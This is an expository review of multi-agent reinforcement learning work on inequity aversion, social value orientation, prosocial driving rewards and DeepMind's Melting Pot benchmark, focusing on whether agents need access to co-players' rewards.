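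In their supplement's simplified model, every defector earns $d$ in the short run and every cooperator earns $c$, with $d > c$, and a share $s$ of a large group cooperates. Guilt with weight $\beta$ lowers a defector's payoff to $d - \beta s(d-c)$ and leaves a cooperator's at $c$, so cooperating gives the higher payoff when $\beta s > 1$. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation once enough agents cooperate, but it has no effect when nobody does. Hughes and colleagues argue that early learning happens to produce several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest. With $\beta = 0.05$, the condition could never hold in a single comparison. It can hold only because the trace causes guilt over the same apple to be subtracted repeatedly, which raises the effective weight to about 1.44.

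In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly. Agents there need to leave certain apples alone, but which ones changes from moment to moment, so guilt is a noisy signal. Envy worked much better. A single envious agent among five fined players who ate too much, and this was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable.

The traces give the envious agent a reason to fire that a selfish agent lacks. When it hits another player, the shooter loses 1 point and the target's trace falls by 50. If the shooter has a trace of 0 and the four others have traces of 4, each of them adds 5 to its envy penalty at every step. The target would take about 100 steps to overtake the shooter again, and until then it adds nothing to the penalty. The shooter's lost point widens its gap with the other three players, but this increases the penalty by less than the hit reduces it.

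Keeping order this way sacrifices a lot of reward, since ten hits cancel out the value of 510 apples. For comparison, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) lists a final collective reward of 485 for selfish agents in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues call the method grossly inefficient in this game and note that people in laboratory experiments also waste a great deal on punishment.

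Even so, the collective reward improved in both games. Jaques and colleagues report 275 for inequity-averse groups and 89 for selfish ones in Cleanup, and 750 and 485 in Harvest. The Harvest figures need some caution because Jaques and colleagues discarded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. They did so because a group with one fewer agent eating apples scores well without learning any restraint, and they report that such runs were also discarded in the 2018 experiments.

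### The penalty has to arrive on time

To test why the penalties work, Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity signal, so that an agent received its penalty some time after the rewards that caused it. In Cleanup, the delay removed the benefit of guilt. In Harvest, envious agents learned to police effectively only if the penalty coincided with the overeating.

A fairness term in the objective also has to respond quickly, because a learning algorithm has trouble connecting the slow damage to a Harvest patch with the apple-picking that caused it. The gap between two players' reward traces opens as soon as one player starts taking more than the others. Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system", which gives the agent an immediate penalty to learn from instead of a distant one.

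This affects how agents with private rewards could share them. If a fleet operator disclosed its vehicles' rewards once a day, another company's vehicles could not use them to compute a penalty while driving. Those vehicles could still use the rewards in training if each reward had a time stamp and the learning algorithm waited for the report, because an engineer could then reconstruct each trace at the right step.

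### Weaker results with two players

Inequity aversion has done less well when other researchers have used it as a baseline for their own methods. Yang and colleagues tested it in two-player Cleanup on small maps. They set $\alpha$ to 0 and $\beta$ to 0.05 and removed the fining beam, so only guilt could have an effect. The agents found apples but then competed for them, and they earned clearly less than agents that could reward each other for cleaning.

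Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, also used two players, and made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. Over ten runs, inequity-averse pairs earned 0.14 per step on average, selfish pairs 0.12, and pairs trained on the average reward 0.18. Results for the inequity-averse pairs varied widely, with both agents cleaning in two runs, only one cleaning in seven runs, and neither cleaning in the last. Their rewards were more equal than those of selfish pairs, mainly because the free rider left some apples for its partner. Inequity-averse pairs cleaned no more in total than selfish pairs did.

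In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair did worse than the selfish pair (0.43 against 0.49 per step). That comparison used a single random seed, and the selfish pair already shared almost equally, so a fairness penalty had little inequality to correct.

Wei and colleagues' own method did much better, at 0.31 in Cleanup and 0.72 in Harvest. It combines concern for the partner's reward with a preference for equality and applies both to the returns that follow an action, whereas inequity aversion uses rewards already received. But it needs the same information, and the paper explicitly states that each agent knows how much the others receive.

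These tests give some weight to an objection from an anonymous reviewer of the 2018 paper, who thought its experiments were too selective to show that inequity aversion helps in general. They don't refute the paper's results, which concern groups of five. Hughes and colleagues themselves list the mix of agents in a group as another setting that a designer has to get right for each game.

To avoid tuning $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by hand, Wang and colleagues replaced the two fixed penalties with a tiny neural network that turns all five traces into a social reward, and let an evolutionary algorithm choose its weights. Theory predicts that altruism won't evolve if each agent's social reward evolves for that agent's own benefit and agents meet at random. In one version of the method, all five players therefore share a social-reward network, and the algorithm selects these networks by the group's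 collective return. This requires the group's total as well as the individual traces.

### Does the finished policy read the traces?

The learning signal contains every player's trace, so inequity aversion needs access to the traces during training. It is less clear whether the finished policy needs them too. Hughes and colleagues write that agents observe every player's smoothed reward at each step. Taken literally, this makes the traces an input to the policy. But they also define the policy as a function of the agent's own observation, which has size 15 × 15 × 3. Those 675 numbers are the colors of the squares in the agent's window, so they don't include the five traces.

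Later implementations differ on this point:

| Implementation | What the policy network receives | Access to co-players' rewards after training |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The image and a list of all agents' traces | Needed at every step |
| Wang and colleagues | The image and the agent's own last action, reward and social reward | Needed indirectly, to compute the social reward |
| Wei and colleagues | The image only | Not needed |

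In Wang and colleagues' design, the policy never sees a co-player's trace directly. It does receive its own last social reward, which is computed from all five traces and so carries information about the others' rewards. The 2018 paper alone doesn't settle whether it should be read literally, but the literal reading is more likely because Wang's team included Hughes and Leibo, and because Yang and colleagues also passed the traces to the network.

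In Harvest, an envious agent whose policy receives the traces can detect that another player is far ahead, even if that player did all its eating out of view. A policy that receives only the image has to detect overeating from what is visible. If rewards became private, a policy that relies on traces could no longer determine whether anyone deserves a fine.

Smoothing also does nothing to protect privacy, because anyone who sees a trace at two successive steps can recover the reward by subtracting the decayed old value from the new one. If a co-player's trace goes from 4 to 4.9 and the decay is 0.975, the old rewards account for 3.9, so the co-player received a reward of 1.

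### Human-like preferences and private rewards

The privacy concern in the 2018 supplement therefore applies to inequity aversion too. Hughes and colleagues raise it while explaining why they did not train agents on the group's total reward. They argue that doing so assumes away the puzzle of how individuals become altruistic, gives agents more spurious rewards as the group grows, and fits agents too closely to the co-players they trained with. They add that the collective reward may be unavailable in realistic environments, "for privacy reasons for example." But inequity aversion requires each player's reward separately, and anyone who has those can add them up, so any privacy rule that hides the total must also hide the traces.

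Jaques and colleagues, who again include Hughes and Leibo, acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to let agents view one another's rewards. Their alternative gives an agent a bonus for influencing what its co-players do. In the version with fully independent training, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and estimates how those actions would have changed if it had acted differently. This version scored 392 in Cleanup, compared with 275 for inequity aversion, but 588 in Harvest, compared with 750 for inequity aversion. A different version scored 1,073 in Harvest, but it computed influence from the co-players' policy networks, which a competitor is no more likely to share than its rewards.

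The supplement gives two reasons for studying human-like preferences anyway. One is to find out which individual tendencies lead groups of people to cooperate. The other is to build agents with the same tendencies, in the hope that they will handle complicated social situations as people do.

To check that their agents behaved like people, Hughes and colleagues built small versions of the *dictator game*, in which a person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger. A selfish player would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%. In each version, two agents are in separate rooms with apples, and one has a button. Selfish agents essentially never pressed it. Guilt-averse agents pressed it to send their own uneaten apples to the other room, although this could only reduce their reward. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbor's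 apples, without gaining anything.

Access to everyone's rewards is a reasonable assumption in a model of human behavior in such experiments. The person in a dictator game knows what both players will get, because the experimenter has said how much money there is. The assumption is much stronger for an agent that has to act among strangers, since people outside the laboratory judge who is better off from what they can see and hear. An agent could likewise compare estimated rewards, but it would still need a common scale, because a gap between two reward traces means little if one player's apple is worth twice as much as another's.

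### Guilty agents among selfish ones

Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", citing as evidence that nearly everyone in the group has to be guilty for cooperation to emerge. Under the formula, an agent with guilt but no envy is penalized only when it is ahead. When a selfish player eats everything and the guilty agent falls behind, the guilty agent's social term is zero, so only its own lost apples discourage it from letting this continue. An envious agent does respond, but it does so by giving up some of its own reward to fine others.

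An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues asked what the method is for, given this weakness. The reviewer asked why a designer who controls every agent wouldn't simply optimize the joint reward, and whether guilt is a bad idea if the designer controls only some of them. The question is harder to answer when rewards are private, because a designer who controls every agent can most easily obtain the traces.

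That designer may still have reason to prefer inequity aversion, because training on the total can leave some agents with nothing. When Jaques and colleagues trained Cleanup agents to value the group's reward, they found no solution scoring above 20 in which every agent earned something. In Wei and colleagues' two-player Cleanup, pairs trained on the average reward scored 0.06 on a scale where 1 means equal rewards. Inequity-averse pairs scored 0.60 but collected about a fifth less in total.

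## Social value orientation agents, human partners and other drivers

An inequity-averse agent always treats equal rewards as the ideal. Social psychologists describe human preferences more flexibly with a *social value orientation* (SVO), an angle that expresses how a person likes to divide outcomes between themselves and others. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each artificial agent a target angle.

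### The reward angle

If agent $i$ receives $r_i$ and its co-players receive $\bar r_{-i}$ on average, its *reward angle* is

$$\theta(\vec R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the average co-player, and at 90° the co-players get everything. An agent with the target $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ learns from

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(\vec R)\right|$$

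where $w$ sets the cost of missing the target. McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards over time first, as Hughes and colleagues did with reward traces.

Suppose an agent's own reward is 3, the others average 1, the target is 45° and $w = 0.2$. The reward angle is $\arctan(1/3)$, or 18.4°, which falls 26.6° short of the target. That gap is 0.464 radians, so the penalty is 0.09 and the agent learns from 2.91. (In degrees the penalty would be 5.3, more than the agent earned, so the formula probably uses radians.)

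If the others' average rises to 3, the penalty disappears. If it rises to 5, the angle overshoots the target and the agent loses 0.05. A 45° agent is therefore penalized whenever its co-players earn more or less than it does on average. Its own reward counts in full whatever its target, so even a 90° altruist gains 1 from eating an apple, minus any added penalty from the change in angle.

If the co-players' rewards are private and the software replaces them with zeros, the angle is 0° whenever the agent's own smoothed reward is positive. A 45° agent then loses 0.157 at every step. Because this penalty is the same whatever the agent does, the agent learns as if it were selfish.

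### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest whose apples grow in separate patches. For each episode, they drew groups of five at random, so agents could not learn behavior that worked only with four fixed partners.

In the uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. The researchers trained four populations of each kind on each game. For each mixed population, they drew 30 targets from a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. They trained 80 mixed populations per game. The table shows the average collective return and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

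| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
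| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniformly altruistic populations had the highest return in HarvestPatch, but a few agents collected most of it. A 90° agent meets its target when it earns nothing and its co-players earn something. If every agent waited for the others to earn reward, none would earn any. McKee and colleagues found that most agents did the work that benefited the group while a few specialised in taking the reward, against their own preferences. This is a variant of the lazy agent problem that Sunehag and colleagues described.

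The researchers therefore also compared median returns, which a few agents with very high returns cannot inflate. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones; in Cleanup, the medians were 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. They concluded that diversity helps agents learn policies that work in many kinds of groups.

The evidence that diversity itself helps is weaker than it appears from these figures. The best mixed populations had a mean target of 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75° for comparison. At 45°, the mixed populations earned about 100 more than the uniform ones in HarvestPatch, but their returns had a standard deviation of 236, and neither kind earned much in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median in HarvestPatch when the mean target was high, but did not clearly do so in Cleanup. A high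 mean target seems to matter more than the spread around it.

The choice of $w$ may also have favoured altruists, because McKee and colleagues picked the value that worked best for populations of altruistic (90°) agents, which was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. With non-negative rewards, a 45° agent can miss its target by at most 45°, so its largest possible penalty is half that of an altruist.

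The targets changed behaviour in the expected direction. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and were more likely to go to the river while they could still see apples to eat. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch uneaten and kept further away from other players, which reduced the number of agents eating from the same patch.

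### What the finished policy can respond to

The SVO angle appears only in the objective. The policy takes the agent's own 15-by-15 view of the map as input, so the agent needs access to co-players' rewards only during training. After training, an engineer could delete the SVO calculation and the agent would act exactly as before, even among co-players whose rewards are private.

However, the finished policy cannot detect that new partners value different things. It learned to leave apples for others in an environment where every agent was rewarded for eating them, and it would leave just as many for a partner that got nothing from apples and wanted something else. It also can't keep adjusting to its target. If a greedy newcomer takes most of the apples and pushes the agent's reward angle from 45° to 70°, the agent can't measure the gap or learn to close it. Changing the target requires retraining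 the agent.

A frozen policy can still respond to what it sees its partners do. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with a range of SVO targets, froze them, and used them as practice partners for a new agent. The practice partners needed access to each other's rewards during their own training, but the new agent learned only from its own reward. In games based on the Stag Hunt and on Chicken, the new agent learned to adapt to its partners' behavior, which could improve its results with partners it had never met. In a game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to act the same way with every partner and did poorly with unfamiliar ones.

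The payoffs may explain this. In Chicken, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets 0 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so a player benefits from finding out what kind of partner it has. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more in a single encounter with either kind (5 rather than 3 with a cooperator, 1 rather than 0 with a defector), so a selfish learner has a reason to tell partners apart only if some of them retaliate.

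### People paid by the point

A human partner has no reward function that a simulator can read. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, dealt with this by using a scored game, Coins. They trained agents on it and recruited 501 people online to play with the agents. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

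This study replaced the penalty for missing the target with a weighted sum:

$$U_i = r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta$$

At 45° both weights are 0.71, so with two players a 45° agent learns from 0.71 times the sum of the rewards, which amounts to training on the collective return. Taking a partner's coin is worth $0.71 \times (1 - 2) = -0.71$ to this agent and 1 to a selfish agent, whose target is 0°. In training, the selfish agents took coins of both colours and their collective return stayed near zero, while the 45° agents learned to leave each other's coins alone.

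Each agent trained with a copy of itself in the role a person would later take, so the copy's coin score stood in for the person's reward. The SVO module stayed attached during the games with people, but its output goes only to the critic, which does not choose actions. The agents therefore did not use people's scores when playing with them.

Using the coin score in this way assumes that people want points. The researchers made that assumption more realistic by paying participants 10 cents per point in the first study and 2 cents in the second. Participants in the first study rated the 45° agents much warmer than the selfish ones (2.52 against 0.75, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 4). One participant wrote of a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character."

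But people wanted more from a partner than points. In the third study, 301 participants each played a round with one agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The participant's score predicted this choice with a fit of 0.10, and ratings of the agent's warmth and competence predicted it with a fit of 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no predictive value and 1 is the maximum. In the first two studies, participants tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent, once the researchers had accounted for warmth. An agent trained to raise its partner's score would not learn about these preferences.

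Participants gave their ratings after each round, but the agents never received them. McKee and colleagues suggest that such preferences could become a training objective, but warn that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. Training on ratings would at least base the reward on what people reported instead of the designer's assumptions.

### What other drivers want

Other drivers don't even have a coin score. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, point out that a human driver's utility and SVO are unknown and that the driver cannot communicate them to an autonomous car. Their cars learn instead from quantities they can observe. An autonomous car's reward includes the utility of each nearby human-driven car (the paper's example is speed), which counts for less the further away that car is. The reward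 also includes a bonus when a merging vehicle joins the highway.

A companion paper by Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, writes the reward in terms of angles:

$$R_i = r_i\cos\phi + \left(R_i^{\text{AV}}\sin\theta + R_i^{\text{HV}}\cos\theta\right)\sin\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the car's SVO, and $\theta$ sets how it weights other autonomous vehicles (AV) against human-driven vehicles (HV). In the main experiments, $\theta$ was 45°, which weights the two groups equally. Four autonomous cars shared a simulated highway with 20 human-driven ones while another vehicle tried to merge. When the merging vehicle was human-driven, the merge failed in 74% of episodes if only one autonomous car was altruistic and in 12% if all four were. The best value of $\phi$ lay between pure selfishness and pure altruism.

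The cars share their observations by radio, but not their rewards. Each car computes the whole "other" term from its own observations and those it receives. The designers therefore replaced a number that only a simulator could supply with one that a car could, in principle, keep calculating on a real road. The trained policy doesn't need either number, since it takes the positions, speeds and recent actions of nearby vehicles as input.

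This substitution assumes that drivers are better off when they go faster, that nearby drivers matter more than distant ones, and that the merging driver wants to merge at this ramp. The last assumption had the most influence, because the merging bonus had about ten times the effect of the other terms. The cars mostly learned to make merges succeed. Toghi and colleagues acknowledge in the first paper that they designed this bonus by hand for one driving scenario. The cars would have no such bonus to learn from at a roundabout unless an engineer wrote one.

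*SocialDriveGen* (2025), which generates simulated traffic, argues that a driver generally can't observe another driver's goals, so altruism can realistically extend only to things the driver can infer, such as the other's safety and comfort. By that standard, the merging bonus assumes too much knowledge of the other driver's goal, although that goal is easy to infer when the other car is on a ramp that is about to end.

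Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, used stand-ins closer to safety and comfort. A single autonomous car merges into simulated traffic and learns from $U_{\text{self}}\cos\phi + U_{\text{others}}\sin\phi$. The second part is

$$U_{\text{others}} = w_3 G_0 - w_4 G_c + w_5\min(V - V_T,\, 0)$$

where $G_0$ is the size of the gap the car merges into, $G_c$ is its distance from the middle of that gap, $V$ is its speed and $V_T$ is the speed of the car behind. The last term is a penalty for merging so slowly that the car behind would have to brake.

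At $\phi = 45°$ the two utilities should count equally, but the weights inside them already reflect a judgement about whose interests matter. Suppose the merging car is already slower than the car behind. Slowing down by another metre per second then lowers the others' utility by eight times as much as it lowers the speed term in the merging car's own utility. Another designer could choose a different ratio and still describe the car as having $\phi = 45°$.

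Poots tested each target on 100 merges in medium traffic. The only collision was at 0°. Hard braking occurred nine times at 0°, twice at 45° and seven times at 90°.

The poor result at 90° shows that the outcome depends heavily on which interests the designer assigns to each driver. Poots treats going faster than the car in front as bad for the merging car, which may then have to brake. A 90° car gives its own interests no weight, so it was not directly penalized for closing in on the car ahead. In 9% of its merges, it would have hit that car within ten seconds if both had kept their speed. This never happened with the selfish car. The driver in front presumably also wants to avoid a collision, but the formula did not include that interest.

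The human drivers in all these experiments were software models. Poots also judged the merges partly by gap position and the risk of collision with the car behind, which are both closely related to terms in the reward. The results therefore show that a car can learn courtesy as its designer defined it, but not whether real drivers would find its driving courteous.

Two studies of route choice use travel time as a stand-in for other drivers' rewards. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) gives each automated vehicle statistics on how long others spent in traffic. Its "social" setting weights the vehicle's own travel time and the average for all traffic equally. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) penalizes each vehicle for the extra travel time it imposes on others. In a simulation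 of a real road network, six out of ten automated vehicles had shorter journeys with this penalty than when trained only on their own travel time.

Travel time is easier to measure than a driver's satisfaction, but a car can't observe how long other drivers' journeys take. A traffic authority or navigation company would have to collect those times and pass them on, so the method still depends on information from other road users. It also assumes that every driver wants the quickest journey, though some would accept a slower one to avoid a toll.

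### Altruism and fairness in one formula

Wei and colleagues posted their combination of altruism and fairness in July 2026, although their manuscript has the format of a 2022 conference paper. For two players, the formula is

$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $R$ is a return, $\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own return, and $\rho$ controls fairness. At $\rho = 1$, $u$ is a weighted sum of the returns. Lower values of $\rho$ reduce $u$ when the returns are unequal. For example, with $\alpha = 0.3$, returns of 3 for the agent and 1 for its partner give $u = 1.6$ at $\rho = 1$ and $u = 1.43$ at $\rho = 0.2$. Returns of 2 each give $u = 2$ in both cases.

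In two-player Cleanup with an unreliable cleaning beam, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, but in pairs trained on the average reward, one agent always left the cleaning to the other. When Wei and colleagues varied the two settings separately, lowering $\alpha$ made the pair clean more, while lowering $\rho$ divided the cleaning and the apples more evenly with little change in total cleaning. At the smallest $\alpha$, equality fell sharply, much as it did in the uniformly altruistic populations of McKee and colleagues.

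The method still reads every agent's rewards, but only during training. Because the formula uses returns, a learner can calculate $u$ after an episode from a complete log of everyone's rewards.

If that log is private and the software enters zero for the partner's return, the formula reduces to $u = \alpha^{1/\rho}R_{\text{self}}$. With the Cleanup settings of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, this is about $0.0024\,R_{\text{self}}$. The agent would then train on a selfish objective, with a learning signal about 400 times smaller than its own return.

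## Melting Pot: a test that withholds co-players' rewards

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* introduces Melting Pot, a benchmark that DeepMind released in 2021. It places trained agents among co-players they have never met and gives them no access to anyone else's reward. Most of the agents described so far were tested with familiar partners, or partners with the same kind of training. The paper gives the example of a car maker, which would also need to know how its self-driving cars behave among human drivers and rival cars they have never met, and whether they still behave well once they make up most of the traffic.

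### How a test works

In Melting Pot, a *substrate* is a game without its players: the map, the objects and the rules, including the rules for rewards. A *background population* is a set of bots that DeepMind trained in advance. A *scenario* is a substrate with some of these bots in it, and the agents under test, called *focal* agents, fill the remaining places. Focal agents can train on the substrate for as long as their designers like, but they never train in a scenario or learn during the test.

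In *resident mode*, focal agents outnumber the bots. In one resident scenario for Cleanup, four focal agents share the map with three bots that eat apples and never clean. In *visitor mode*, the bots are the majority. In one visitor scenario, three focal agents join four bots that clean the river and rarely eat, so the focal agents score best by eating.

The score is the average return of the $m$ focal agents:

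$$\bar R_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{focal}} R_i$$

The bots' returns don't count toward the score, so a visitor that takes ten apples the bots would otherwise have collected scores the same as one that finds ten apples no other agent could have reached.

The test draws each focal agent independently from the trained group, which makes a fixed division of labour risky. If training in Cleanup produces two agents that clean and five that only eat, a draw of four will contain no cleaner about 26% of the time. Another test, *universalisation*, fills every place with copies of a single trained agent. It involves no strangers, so it can show whether a group depended on its members doing different jobs.

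The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

### What the agents may know

Melting Pot places almost no limits on training, so researchers may alter the substrate to give agents their co-players' rewards and observations. The test scenarios provide neither kind of privileged information, and the 2021 paper warns that "policies that rely on it will generalize poorly". The paper suggests using the information for side tasks that improve what a network learns, which presumably could include predicting a co-player's upcoming reward.

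A programmer can easily build a policy that fails under this rule. Documentation from PyTorch, the machine-learning library, shows that when a user loads Melting Pot's version of Harvest, the seven agents receive an entry called COLLECTIVE_REWARD along with the image. If the programmer passes every entry to the policy network, instead of using COLLECTIVE_REWARD only in the training objective, the agent will lack part of its input in the test.

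The bots can use information that focal agents lack. DeepMind trained many of them on invented rewards tied to events inside the simulator, then used short scripts to combine the resulting behaviours. For example, one Cleanup bot cleans only if other players are cleaning. Its script can react to the simulator's record of events, while a focal agent has to work out who is cleaning from the image it sees.

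### Selfish and prosocial versions of the same agents

DeepMind trained three algorithms on the first set of games. A3C is a standard actor-critic method, V-MPO is a newer one that had done well on single-agent tasks, and OPRE was designed for games with several players. Each also had a *prosocial* version, trained on the group's reward. Joel Leibo, one of Melting Pot's creators, explained in the GitHub thread *Baseline Model Architecture* (kinalmehta, 2022) that the team had replaced each agent's reward at every step with the sum of everyone's. The policies took in the image, the agent's inventory, whether its beam was ready to fire, and its previous action. None of them received any player's reward as input.

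The prosocial versions did worse overall. Excluding zero-sum games, where the total reward is always zero, the 2021 results cover 62 test scenarios. The prosocial version had the higher return in 11 of them with A3C, 14 with OPRE and 19 with V-MPO. Cleanup accounts for seven of the 11, four of the 14 and seven of the 19.

The table gives V-MPO's average returns in six games, first for the selfish version and then for the prosocial one. In the three matrix games, eight players collect tokens that stand for the two possible moves, then fire a beam at another player to play a round. In Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules to keep two food-producing reactions going.

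| Game | Training partners | Copies of one agent | Unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0.0 / 188.6 | 0.9 / 13.5 | 0.0 / 28.4 (three bots that never clean) |
| Harvest, open map | 16.3 / 65.7 | 16.3 / 65.9 | 16.2 / 24.5 (two bots that overharvest) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7.3 / 18.6 | 7.2 / 18.3 | 21.3 / 6.0 (seven cooperators) |
| Chicken | 12.5 / 22.3 | 11.5 / 21.5 | 76.7 / 33.7 (seven doves) |
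| Stag Hunt | 26.8 / 25.4 | 25.2 / 23.5 | 20.8 / 3.7 (seven hare hunters) |
| Metabolic Cycles | 185.6 / 73.7 | 6.9 / 0.4 | 148.2 / 26.3 (bots that favour one reaction) |

These figures come from one training run per game and algorithm, so small differences may be due to chance, though large ones are harder to explain that way. In the open Harvest game, selfish agents earned about half as much as agents moving at random (30.0), because they stripped the patches early. Prosocial agents earned twice as much as the random ones, but only when they played among themselves.

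### Why the prosocial agents did worse

The prosocial policies had never received rewards as input, so withholding rewards in the test cannot explain any of these results. The 2021 paper attributes the poor results in some games to exploitation by defectors, because agents that had met only cooperators during training had learned only to cooperate. This explanation fits some of the results, but the returns suggest several other causes.

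In some games, the prosocial agents already scored lower than the selfish ones in training. In Metabolic Cycles, prosocial V-MPO earned 73.7 with its training partners, against 185.6 for the selfish version, and prosocial OPRE earned 5.1 against 237.9. These agents' scores therefore had little room to fall when they met unfamiliar co-players. The lazy agent problem and difficulty with credit assignment probably caused the low training scores.

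Cleanup looks more like a problem of fixed jobs. Prosocial V-MPO earned 188.6 with its training partners but only 13.5 when copies of one agent filled all seven places. That test had no strangers and nobody to exploit the group. If all seven copies habitually eat apples or all habitually clean the river, the other job goes undone. When six prosocial agents instead played with a stranger, a bot that cleans as long as somebody else does, their average return rose to 250.5. Selfish training can also produce fixed jobs, since the return of selfish V-MPO agents fell from 185.6 to 6.9 when they were copied in Metabolic Cycles.

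The pattern was reversed in the open Harvest game. Copying one prosocial agent barely changed the group's return (65.7 and 65.9), so the group did not depend on specialists. The return fell to 24.5 when two of the sixteen players were bots that overharvest, and to 13.4 when six were. This looks like exploitation, similar to what Guo and colleagues found when they added a selfish agent to Harvest. The prosocial agents had apparently not learned to drive off players who overharvest.

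In Chicken, the prosocial agents hardly failed. A prosocial V-MPO visitor earned more among seven doves (33.7) than with its training partners (22.3). The selfish visitor ranks far above it, with 76.7, only because it played hawk against every dove it met and Melting Pot's score leaves out the doves' losses. The prosocial agents had learned to raise everyone's reward, and when DeepMind measured the bots' returns separately, the bots earned more on average with prosocial visitors than with selfish ones.

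Exploitation can't fully explain the prosocial visitors' poor results in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they did badly even among bots that cooperate. V-MPO's return fell from 18.6 to 6.0. The rule for ties may be one reason. When two cooperators play a round, the one that fired the beam stays in the game and the other disappears for 200 steps. An agent trained on the total reward has little incentive to be the one that stays, so it may have let the bots fire first and spent much of the episode out of play.

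Stag Hunt needs another explanation. A player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing when the partner hunts stag alone and gets 0. The prosocial visitors who earned 3.7 among hare hunters probably kept hunting stag, which had worked with their training partners. Such a coordination failure would hurt any agent that had learned one convention and couldn't drop it.

Agapiou and colleagues later retuned the algorithms, changed the scenarios and trained each agent three times. Prosocial agents still did worse overall, but Stag Hunt was now among the games where they did best, along with Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of Harvest. Because their weakness in Stag Hunt disappeared after these changes, it is weak evidence for claims about prosocial training in general.

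Averages across games can also mislead, because Melting Pot rescales each score relative to the worst and best agents it has for that scenario. In Coins, an agent moving at random loses so many points that every trained agent looks good by comparison. But Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained policies and found that none had learned to cooperate.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

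Withholding co-players' rewards can only hurt the performance of a policy that takes them as input, so a clean experiment has to start by training such a policy. A researcher could train groups on the total reward in Cleanup and give each policy everyone's recent rewards as an extra input. Comparison groups would have the same network and objective, but that input would always be blank.

The researcher would then test the reward-reading groups under four conditions, with familiar or unfamiliar partners and with the rewards supplied or withheld. Withholding the rewards among familiar partners would measure the drop in performance from the missing input alone, and supplying them among unfamiliar partners would measure the drop from the change of partners alone. The two drops might not simply add up, because an agent that already knows its partners' habits may have little use for their rewards,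 while with unfamiliar partners those rewards could be the best clue to who is going hungry.

The results would also depend on which unfamiliar co-players are used. Agents from a separate run of the same training would be no more inclined to defect, so testing with them would show how far a group had adapted to its own members. Using bots that free-ride would also test how the group handles exploitation. Repeating the tests with agents trained on their own rewards would show how much the prosocial objective contributes. Reporting the co-players' returns as well would help distinguish agents that give up reward to help others from agents that simply perform badly.

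Access to rewards during training is worth testing separately. In his reply to kinalmehta, Leibo expected that critics with more information about the whole game could improve results. But he thought such critics might also make agents adapt too closely to one another's behaviour and do worse with unfamiliar co-players, and he called for research on this. If he is right, using other agents' rewards in training could lower test scores even though the finished policy never needs them.

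### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that attracted more than 100 teams, 23 of which reached the final round. The organisers chose four games (Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a berry-planting game and a game about claiming territory) and ranked the finalists on 51 unseen scenarios. Eight teams beat the best of DeepMind's earlier agents.

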